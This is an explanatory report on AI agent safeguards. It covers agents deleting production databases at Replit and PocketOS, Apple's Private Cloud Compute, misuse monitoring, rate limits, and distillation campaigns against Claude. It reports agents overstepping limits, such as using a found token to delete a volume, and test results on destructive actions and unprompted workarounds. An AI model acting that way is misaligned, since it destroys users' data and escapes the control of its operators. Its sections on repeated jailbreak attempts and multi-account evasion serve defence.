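Within days of Lemkin's posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. An app finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which contains an address and a password. According to Replit's current documentation, this setting points to the development database in the agent's session and to the production database in the published app. The agent can therefore write and test code on the development database, and the same code will use the production database once the user publishes it.

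The agent sometimes needs to look at live data, for example to find out why a customer's order is missing. For this, Replit gives it a read replica, a continuously updated copy of the production database that the agent can read but not change. A new order may take a moment to appear in the copy. If the agent tries to delete an order, the command fails and the production database is unaffected.

A replica is not a backup, however, because it soon copies every change in the production database, including deletions. Replit has separate tools for restoring lost data, and its support staff can recover a whole production database within seven days of its removal.

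The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the structure of the development database to production. If the agent has deleted a column in development, publishing can delete the live column and everything in it. Renaming a column can also lose its data if the user doesn't confirm that the change is a rename. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, so the protection depends on whether the user understands the warning.

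The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages. A user can connect an app to an outside database by saving the database's address and password among the app's secrets, which the agent can check. If that password allows changes, the read-only replica offers no protection. Replit tells users not to paste production passwords into a chat, which would give the agent a stronger credential.

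Older apps had another gap. When someone copied an app, Replit also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions shared one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's incident.

The main drawback is that the agent can find an error in a live record but can't correct it directly. The user has to open the production database, turn on editing and make the change by hand. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent only plans and discusses. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

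### What Railway and Cursor changed

Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but not those made through its API. The code that Abdelwahab published made the delay optional and deleted a volume immediately if the request left out certain details. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to volume deletions made through the API (*Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). It also began delaying the deletion of backups.

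Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a code sent by text message. That would prevent more mistakes but interrupt the automated scripts that Railway's customers use to delete volumes they no longer need. With a delay, those scripts work as before, and the owner gets an email with a link to restore the volume.

The delay has helped at least one customer. In August 2026, a user who had accidentally deleted a database service learned that the volume was still intact and that the emailed link would cancel its deletion (egartei5, in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*). The delay also confused another customer, who saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the commands had failed and kept repeating them (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*).

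Delayed deletion only works if someone notices in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes. If an agent deleted a volume on a Friday evening and nobody checked until Monday, the 48 hours would be over. The delay also doesn't apply if an agent deletes the records inside a volume but leaves the volume in place.

Railway made less progress on tokens. Abdelwahab promised only to reconsider how customers choose a token's scope, and in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, customers were still asking for narrower tokens. For agents, Railway recommends a separate connection with a fixed set of tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the connection leaves no token on the computer. An agent that finds an old token can still bypass the connection and call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did, so Abdelwahab's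 claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. According to Crane, a Cursor team member had admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Guardrails inside a coding tool are harder to get right than a token's scope, because they must recognise a dangerous command. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with an ordinary web request, which developers also use for thousands of harmless tasks.

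### The case that people were to blame

Several commentators argue that these were ordinary operational mistakes. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) attributes the PocketOS deletion to human design choices, particularly excessive access and fragile backups. Priebe (2026), in *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, says the lesson is about governance and controls. Many users on X blamed PocketOS itself. In a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane asked whether a driver is at fault when the airbags they paid for turn out not to exist.

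The April 13 deletion supports the commentators' view, since that customer lost a production volume through the same API function and described it as their own mistake. Fortune (2026) reports another case that supports their view. Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to destroy the live site, including a database with years of course data.

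In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev describes approving the deletion. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems based on a file listing what exists. While deleting unwanted duplicates, Claude unpacked an archive that replaced this list with the production system's. It then suggested deleting everything on the list at once. Grigorev agreed without knowing that the list had changed, so asking for approval didn't prevent the deletion.

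Better permissions would have prevented the damage at Replit and PocketOS, as the commentators say, but the agents' behaviour also mattered, because broad permissions are more dangerous with an agent that will try whatever seems to work. PocketOS's token had been in its file without causing harm, and a developer fixing a login problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and use it to delete a disk.

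Anthropic had reported a similar tendency in Opus 4.6 two months before the incident. When Anthropic gave the model impossible tasks on a simulated computer, it often found workarounds without asking, even when the system prompt discouraged this. For example, it used exposed APIs after being told to work only through the graphical interface. However, Anthropic's tests also found it more cautious than its predecessor about risky actions such as deleting data volumes.

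Better training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time on a test of destructive actions in production systems, while the later Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. In another test, set in Claude Code and using prefilled text, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

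In July 2026, the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent had unrestricted permissions, and the developer's backups saved only part of the data.

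## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: data the operator cannot read

Read-only credentials stop an agent from deleting data but don't keep the data private. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers. It designed PCC so that nobody except the user can read a request, not even the staff who run the servers. The design mainly guards against insiders and anyone who has stolen an insider's password or gained physical access to a server.

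### Why encryption alone is not enough

In an end-to-end encrypted service such as iMessage, only the users' devices have the keys, so the servers pass on messages they can't decrypt. A cloud model can't work this way because the server must decrypt a request before the model can process it, and the operator could then copy the text.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, so the operator would not be able to read it. But it was too slow for large models in the cloud, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a security company's review of Apple's 2024 announcement.

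Apple avoids the problem where it can by running smaller models on the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that a Mac proofread and rewrote text locally but used PCC to summarise it or turn it into a table. The Mac didn't show the user where the text was being processed, and had no setting to keep all processing local.

Many cloud providers promise not to store or misuse requests. Apple points out that a provider can break such a promise without any bad intent. A software update might log more than intended, or an administrator making an emergency backup might copy user data. Criminals also target administrators' passwords because they give such broad access. Outsiders cannot check whether any of this has happened.

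### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC and built at least one technical mechanism for each.

| Requirement | What it means | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | The server deletes the request, and discards its storage keys at every reboot |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technology keeps the promises, so they don't depend on staff following rules | Servers run only code that Apple has signed |
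| No privileged runtime access | Even engineers fixing an outage can't reach user data | Servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general log |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't pick out one person's requests without attacking the whole system | Requests carry no identity, and the system spreads them across servers |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software that handles requests | Phones refuse servers whose software isn't in a public log |

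A remote shell lets an administrator type commands on a distant machine. Leaving it out has the same advantage as leaving out the bank's transfer function, because an attacker with a stolen password has no shell to log in to. Engineers can't add a shell while the server is running, because the server doesn't load new code.

In case deletion fails, each server also encrypts its storage with random keys, which it creates every time it starts and never saves. If a bug leaves part of a request on the disk, the next reboot makes that data unreadable.

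Engineers get only the server measurements and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. Trail of Bits notes that this restriction could make the service less reliable. It could also keep the people responsible for the model from noticing that users' requests no longer resemble its training data, a mismatch that tends to make answers worse.

### How a phone checks a server

Before sending anything, the phone requests attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a server is running. The proof is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it, so Apple's checks begin at the factory. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre, with an observer from outside the company. Apple then issues a certificate for keys tied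 to the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that prevents its keys from being copied.

The server's attestation includes measurements of all its code, which change if the code changes. The phone compares the measurements with a transparency log, a public list of every PCC release. Apple can add entries to the log, but outsiders can detect it if Apple removes one. If the measurements match a release in the log, the phone encrypts its request so that the server can read it. Otherwise, the phone sends nothing.

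Private Cloud Compute puts a hard limit on Apple's own engineers. If one secretly installs a version of the server software that saves every request, its measurements won't match the log, so phones won't send requests to that server.

Private Cloud Compute is a weaker limit on Apple as a company. Apple signs the software and, as Trail of Bits points out, effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple decided to spy on users, or a government forced it to, it could add a release that does so to the log, and phones would accept it. The log entry would be permanent public evidence, which makes secret surveillance risky for Apple. But Apple has promised only to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, so a bad release could handle requests for weeks before anyone outside could examine it.

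### Tokens that don't identify the user

Apple needs to know that a request comes from an eligible device without learning which device. It uses blind signatures, which let a service sign a token without seeing it. PCC's tokens resemble those in the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, an internet standard.

In simplified form, the service publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. The phone picks a random token $m$ and a random number $r$ to disguise it, and sends the service

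$$b = m\,r^{e} \bmod N$$

where "mod $N$" means the remainder after dividing by $N$. The service signs this by raising it to the power $d$. The three numbers are related in such a way that the result is

$$b^{d} = m^{d}\,r \bmod N$$

The phone divides by $r$ and is left with $m^d$, a valid signature on a token that the service never saw.

For example, let $N$ be 33, $e$ be 3 and $d$ be 7. A phone with the token 5 and the random number 2 sends 7, which is the remainder when 5 × 2³ is divided by 33. The service returns 28, and the phone halves it to get the signature 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The service sees only 7 and 28, which could have come from many other tokens, so it won't recognise 5 and 14 when they turn up later. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

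### One request from start to finish

Dittmar and colleagues describe two kinds of token. A granting token shows that a device may use PCC, and the device uses it to obtain a supply of one-time tokens for individual requests. When someone asks an iPhone to summarise an email, the process goes as follows:

1. The phone identifies itself to Apple's identity service, which blindly signs a granting token. This service plays no part in handling requests.
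2. The phone sends the granting token to a separate Apple service through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see the phone's internet address but not the contents, while Apple can see the contents but not the address. Apple's service checks the token and returns a batch of one-time tokens, also blindly signed.
3. A load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, offers the phone a small group that are probably free. It doesn't know who is asking. The phone checks each server's attestation.
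4. The phone encrypts the email and the granting token so that only those servers can read them. It attaches a one-time token and sends everything through the relay.
5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token. It has no key to decrypt the email.
6. A server decrypts the email, checks the granting token, runs the model and returns the summary.
7. The server deletes the email. It also regularly replaces the areas of memory that handle user data, in case anything remains there.

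The phone can skip the first two steps until it runs out of tokens.

An attacker who takes over one server can read only a small share of the requests, and can't choose whose. To use a person's internet address to steer their requests to that server, the attacker would also have to control both the relay and the load balancer. Apple says outsiders can detect a rigged load balancer from statistics on which servers it picks. Trail of Bits doubts this, because an attacker with that much control could probably fake the statistics.

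The separation also depends on Apple and the relay's operator not sharing their records, and it doesn't remove names from the text of a request. An email usually identifies its sender and recipient, so the server that summarises it often has enough information to identify the user. The only protection for that information is that the server can't keep it or pass it on.

### An independent study of the phone's side

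The design depends on the phone's checks, but Apple also writes the software that performs them. Dittmar and colleagues were the first to reverse-engineer this software and compare it with Apple's documents. They studied a Mac and an iPhone that Apple provides for security research, observed the data passing between parts of the system, and altered the stored tokens to see what the servers would accept.

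The devices used the protocol Apple had described. The researchers also found that the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests. They would expect this if the servers delete everything, but it doesn't prove deletion, because a server could save a request and never use it in an answer. As they acknowledge, no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data. The evidence for deletion has to come from inspecting the server's software.

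They also found several differences from the documents and from what the tokens' names suggest:

| Finding | What it affects |
|---|---|
| A stored value can link one-time tokens to the granting token | Privacy, if someone gets access to the server handling the request |
| Outsiders can't reproduce Apple's finished software from source code | How well anyone can verify the privacy claim |
| Servers don't check that the two tokens belong together | Control over who uses PCC |
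| Servers don't check the granting token's signature | Control over who uses PCC, and any future measures against abuse |
| Servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times | Control over who uses PCC |

The last three findings might help someone use PCC more than Apple intends, but they don't let anyone read another person's requests. An attacker still needs at least one valid one-time token. Apple's published code includes a check of the granting token's signature, but that check appears to be switched off.

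The linking value is more serious because Apple's central claim is that nobody can connect requests to a user. In the Privacy Pass standard, each token contains a random number. Apple instead calculates the number in a one-time token from the granting token and an extra value called a salt:

$$\text{number} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{granting token}\,\|\,\text{salt})$$

SHA256 is a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length number, and the bars mean that the two inputs are joined. Someone who has both tokens and the salt can repeat the calculation. If the result matches, the one-time token came from that granting token. Two requests with the same granting token came from the same device.

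Apple limits the risk by giving all three pieces only to the server that processes the request. That server can already read the request and receives the granting token with it, so the salt probably gives an attacker there little extra information. Blind signing also keeps the granting token from revealing the user's name. Still, linked requests reveal more about a person than any single request. According to Apple's code, the salt is for checking that the two tokens belong together, but the servers weren't doing that check.

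The verification problem affects the whole system. With a reproducible build, a researcher can compile the published source code and confirm that the result is identical to the software in use. Dittmar and colleagues could not do this for PCC because Apple publishes only part of its source code. Researchers can examine the compiled programs, but Apple has removed the internal names that would help them understand what each part does. The log proves which program a server is running, but researchers must still work out whether that program does what Apple claims.

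Dittmar and colleagues reported the problems to Apple before submitting the paper. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

### The chatbot Apple didn't offer

Apple had given outside developers no way to send their own prompts to PCC, which is another example of a withheld function. Dittmar and colleagues got around this by turning off two macOS security protections on research machines, and built a chatbot that used Apple's model. Ordinary users would be unwise to do the same, because it leaves a Mac badly exposed.

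The researchers then tested the model from December 2025 to early March 2026. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 16.7% to 22.8% higher than Apple's model, and the gap was wider on a harder version of the test. The gap is little evidence that PCC's privacy protections reduce performance, since nothing in the design requires a weak model.

Apple has since opened an official route, announcing on June 8, 2026 that developers with fewer than two million App Store downloads would get free access to PCC, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). Each user has a daily limit, which is higher for iCloud+ subscribers, according to Apple's video for developers (2026). Apple also claims in the video that researchers have independently verified PCC's privacy. That claim is too strong, because Dittmar's group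 confirmed the design on the phone but found exceptions and couldn't fully check the server software.

### What attestation doesn't cover

A server can run exactly the software in the log and still leak data if that software has a bug. A researcher at the security company Sentry found one in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the bug allowed an attacker to write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's operating data to an outside machine. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, Apple says only that an attacker in a privileged network position "may be able to leak sensitive information".

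Wondrasek (2026) writes in *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* that attestation didn't cover some of the settings files that the server could change. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery of this flaw and fixed it. Wondrasek adds that there is no sign anyone used it against users.

The researcher found the flaw with a tool Apple provides for this purpose. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tool, a virtual research environment that runs PCC's server software, with only small changes, on an ordinary Mac. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Few cloud providers let outsiders examine their servers this closely, so a published flaw in PCC isn't evidence that it is less secure than a system outsiders can't inspect.

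PCC also protects only the data sent to it. As with Grok's image model, protecting one route does not provide complete mediation. A table in *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, lists data that Siri sent to other Apple servers, including information about messages and active apps. Siri still worked when Magid blocked one of these connections. A user who had heard about PCC might reasonably have assumed that it covered everything Siri sent.

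### Moving onto Google's hardware

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in data centres that Apple controlled. In June of that year, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, with Apple's servers remaining in use. Apple had built its new models with the technology behind Google's Gemini models, and the most demanding tasks would run on NVIDIA's processors.

Apple can't redesign other companies' chips, so it relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program and keeps its data encrypted in memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Intel's TDX technology protects a virtual machine, which is software that acts as a separate computer. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the graphics processors that run the model, and Google's Titan chip checks that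 the machine has started with the right software.

| | Apple's own servers | Servers at Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the building | Apple | Google |
| Whose hardware protects the data | Apple's | Intel's, NVIDIA's and Google's |
| How Apple guards against altered hardware | Imaging, seals and repeated inspection | A permanent, verifiable record of every machine |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |

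Users must now trust that three more companies have built their hardware correctly, and that Google will keep intruders away from it. Confidential computing is most convincing as a protection against remote administrators. In 2025, researchers demonstrated attacks that defeated such protections when they had physical access to the machine. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that secure hardware and graphics processors had leaked data. One flaw it discovered let an attacker read another user's model output on the same device, and Apple's chips were among those affected.

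Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several layers of protection against this risk, and Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. Outsiders must be able to inspect all the software on the machine, including the layer beneath the virtual machine, which a cloud provider normally keeps private. Apple and Google built an open-source version of that layer for PCC. The keys that decrypt requests are in a separate virtual machine that has no contact with outside data.

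For any component that could leak user data, attestation must also rely on hardware from at least two independent companies. An attacker who has broken only Intel's protection, for example, can't make a fake server look genuine. This helps less against someone with physical access to the machine, who may be able to attack both companies' hardware. PCC's defense against that attacker depends on Google's physical security and on spreading requests so widely that one compromised server reveals little about any targeted person.

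Apple introduced these protections gradually during a preview period in the summer of 2026, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government orders Google to hand over data that Apple would have fought to protect. If the system works as described, Google has no readable requests to hand over and can't install software that phones would accept. A government could still demand access to the machines, but that would amount to a physical attack on them. It could also order Apple to approve new software, but that would leave an entry in the log.

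### WhatsApp, Google and servers that remember

WhatsApp has a similar problem because it encrypts messages end to end but also wants to offer AI features such as summaries of unread messages. Its Private Processing system, which Meta announced in 2025, has much the same design as PCC, with anonymous credentials, an outside relay and attested servers. It uses other companies' confidential computing hardware, as PCC now does at Google.

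Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on processors that Google designs. For its first release, Google said an external auditor had validated the design, and promised more attestation later to allow deeper independent checks. NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of the system, including the relay, the transparency log and administrators' access. It also looked at crash dumps, because these copies of memory, saved when a program fails, can easily contain a user's data. Such an audit is useful, but it covers the system at one point in time, whereas a phone that checks attestation does so before every request.

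The biggest difference is that Google plans to give its system persistent memory. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced the feature, and Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes it as continuity for assistants across a person's devices. This would make an assistant more useful, because it could recall on a laptop what someone had told it on a phone. But storing memories, unlike deleting everything, leaves data that a later attacker could steal, so the memories need protection for as long as they exist.

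Apple is moving a little in the same direction. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new contents page for PCC's security guide in July 2026. It lists an agent that handles conversations over several turns with "bounded cross-request state", so the server can keep some information between requests. It also lists new tasks, such as describing home security videos and generating images, and each of these additions gives researchers more software to check.

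### Misuse that the provider can't see

The InfoQ article quotes a Reddit user who divides cloud AI into three levels of privacy. At the lowest level, the provider can read and keep everything. At the second, zero data retention, the provider deletes requests after answering them, but customers have to trust it to do so. PCC is at the third, zero operator access, which is the only level designed as a hard limit on the operator, because the system is supposed to make it impossible for anyone at the provider to see a request.

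The same limit makes it harder to catch people who misuse the model. A filter inside a PCC server can still check each request, and Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple's filters are similar to other companies'. But a provider can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a jailbreak prompt until one works. Each version might look like an ordinary failed attempt. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many tasks that each look harmless.

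For this reason, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models in June 2026, even for organisations that previously had zero data retention. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read them. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and every access goes into a log they can't alter.

Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company worked out with more than 100 customers. A customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns of misuse over time and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

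This arrangement should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would be much weaker if the customer were misusing the model, since the warnings would go to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic restricts it to eligible organisations, which reduces that risk but also means it can't replace monitoring for the general public.

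OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, while its existing safeguards for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately. OpenAI wants its new system, Private Safety Processing, to detect these risks by looking for connections between interactions, while keeping zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or answers behind it. The data would stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

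Both companies still have to keep the data to compare requests over time, so neither system is stateless in Apple's original sense. A narrow signal also gives a provider less information for spotting the automated system's mistakes. If the system flags a security tester as a criminal, somebody has to read the conversation to discover the error.

Apple put the granting token inside each encrypted PCC request so that it could later identify a device that misuses the service without learning who owns it. Apple says it doesn't use the token this way yet. Dittmar and colleagues warn that attackers could use the missing signature check to avoid such a measure.

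The more capable Apple's model is, the more serious the misuse Apple could miss by not being able to read requests. When PCC mostly summarised emails, there was little serious misuse to detect. The risk is greater now that outside developers can send their own prompts to a more capable model, and it would be greater still if the model could find unknown security flaws. For now, Apple can block a granting token or limit how many one-time tokens a device receives, which limits the amount of misuse without revealing what anyone asked.

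## Rate limits and the use of many accounts

A provider can count requests without reading them, so even a service as private as Apple's can cap how much each customer uses. A customer can't easily override such a cap, but the cap usually applies to each account separately, and one company can have thousands of accounts.

### How a server enforces a rate limit

Many APIs use a method called a token bucket. The tokens in the bucket are permissions to make a request, not the pieces of text that a model reads. BrightHR's *Rate Limits*, the documentation for a staff management service, describes a simple version in which each request uses up one token. Suppose a customer's bucket holds up to 60 tokens and gains one per second:

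1. A request arrives with the customer's API key, and the server looks up the account.
2. The server adds the tokens gained since the last request, up to a total of 60.
3. If the bucket has at least one token, the server removes one and passes the request to the model.
4. If the bucket is empty, the server returns an error (number 429), and the model never receives the request.

A customer with a full bucket who sends 100 requests at once gets 60 answers and 40 errors. Ten seconds later, the bucket has ten tokens again. If the bucket holds $B$ tokens and gains $r$ per second, the most requests anyone can make in $T$ seconds is

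$$B + rT$$

In this example, that is 3,660 in an hour.

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Claude's API may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, which leaves little room for bursts.

The provider counts usage on its own server, so neither a prompt nor a request setting can change the count. Anthropic, for example, counts the text Claude actually writes, so changing the maximum answer length doesn't affect the cap on output. Extra API keys don't raise the limits either, because Anthropic sets them for a whole organisation. After an error, the server sends the customer's software a wait time, as AWS documents, and retrying sooner only produces more errors.

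An agent that has only an API key can't raise its own limit. Someone logged in to the account can ask for a higher one, and Anthropic raises limits automatically as an account builds up a history of use.

The server also has to count every use. Apple's servers accepted the same one-time token two to five times, so a batch of 100 tokens could have covered 200 to 500 requests.

### What a cap can count

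Caps on requests, data, spending and irreversible actions limit different kinds of harm. The first three examples below are Anthropic's limits for Start, its lowest standard tier, and the fourth is hypothetical.

| What the cap counts | Example | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,000 a minute to Claude Fable 5.2 | The number of attempts | A single harmful request |
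| Volume of data | 500,000 tokens of text in and 100,000 out per minute | How fast someone can copy large amounts of text | Theft of something short, such as a password |
| Spending | $500 a month | The bill | Any harm that costs less |
| Irreversible actions | One deletion a day | Repeated damage | Deletion of the most important database |

A customer is limited by whichever cap they reach first. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the output cap of 100,000 tokens a minute allows only 100 answers a minute, well below the request cap of 4,000 a minute.

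Anthropic's input cap doesn't count text that its system has recently processed and stored. If 80% of a customer's input is stored text, a cap of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. This helps customers who send the same long instructions with every request. It also helps someone who keeps trying small variations on a long jailbreak prompt, although each attempt still counts as a request.

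### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.5\%$ and a cap of 20 attempts a day per account, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | With one account | In one day |
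|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1 day | 1 account |
| 100 | 39% | 5 days | 5 accounts |
| 500 | 92% | 25 days | 25 accounts |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50 days | 50 accounts |

The cap delays an attacker who has one account, but an attacker with 25 accounts can do 25 days' work in one.

Real API limits are much looser because they have to leave room for ordinary business use. At 200 tokens per answer, the Start tier's output cap for Fable 5.2 allows 500 answers a minute, enough for 1,000 attempts in two minutes. A provider can't limit every customer to 20 requests a day. It could apply such a low cap only to suspicious requests, but it would then need a classifier to recognise them.

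Real attempts are also not independent, which can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model answers one in ten forbidden requests 5% of the time and never answers the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks a request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 10% chance of success, not the 39% expected if attempts were independent. Anthropic's figures for planted instructions show a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate was 4.7% on single attempts and 63.0% after a hundred, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 99%.

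Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting its private reasoning. Most failed, but the company used those that worked in a larger campaign. The formula therefore probably overstates the danger from someone who repeats one prompt and understates the danger from a skilled attacker who has the resources to experiment.

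### The copying campaigns

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

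Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

The February totals average about 667 exchanges per account. Anthropic now allows Start-tier customers 1,000 requests a minute on its Claude Opus 4 models, so an account could send that many in 40 seconds. Spread over a year, they come to fewer than two a day per account. A per-account cap low enough to stop this would make Claude useless to other customers.

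The average hides large differences. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies thousands of exchanges for each. Later campaigns varied just as much:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 667 in total |
| Alibaba, April to June | Nearly 29 million | Nearly 25,000 | About 1,160 in total |
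| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 that day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, a ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

The April-to-June figures for Alibaba come from a letter that Anthropic sent to US senators and White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges.

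A cap of 50 exchanges a day would not have affected Moonshot's average account. Under the same cap, Alibaba would have needed about 60,000 accounts to do the work of its busiest day. A cap can therefore make copying more expensive, but only if new accounts are hard to get.

Some copying doesn't require an account. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. Each of those users could have stayed well within any rate limit.

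### Making accounts harder to multiply

Identity checks make each extra account harder to open. In 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID, and it may also ask for a selfie. It requires the physical document and rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs. A network of 20,000 accounts would be much harder to build if each account required a different person with a photo ID.

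Anthropic checks only some users, such as those whose accounts show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Proxy services also use stolen API keys. A key stolen from a customer who has already passed the checks gives the service access to a verified account, probably with higher limits than a new one.

A payment check can reveal that many accounts use the same card. A shared card was one of the signs that linked DeepSeek's accounts, along with identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. The check works less well when each account has its own card number. Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts paid with virtual cards, signed up with disposable email addresses and connected through home internet addresses.

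Cross-account detection looks for signs that separate accounts are working together. Anthropic repeatedly saw prompts asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A single request like this is harmless and refusing it would make no sense, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

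Once a provider has linked the accounts, it can act against the organisation behind them, but the copying may continue. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

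A company can also spread its requests across several providers, each of which sees only part of the campaign. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions whose heavy use suggests a team is sharing them.

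Other defences make each account less useful for copying. For example, Anthropic restricts edits to earlier parts of a conversation because people used such edits to extract Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, another Chinese company, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards. It switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

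### Replies to the accusations

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

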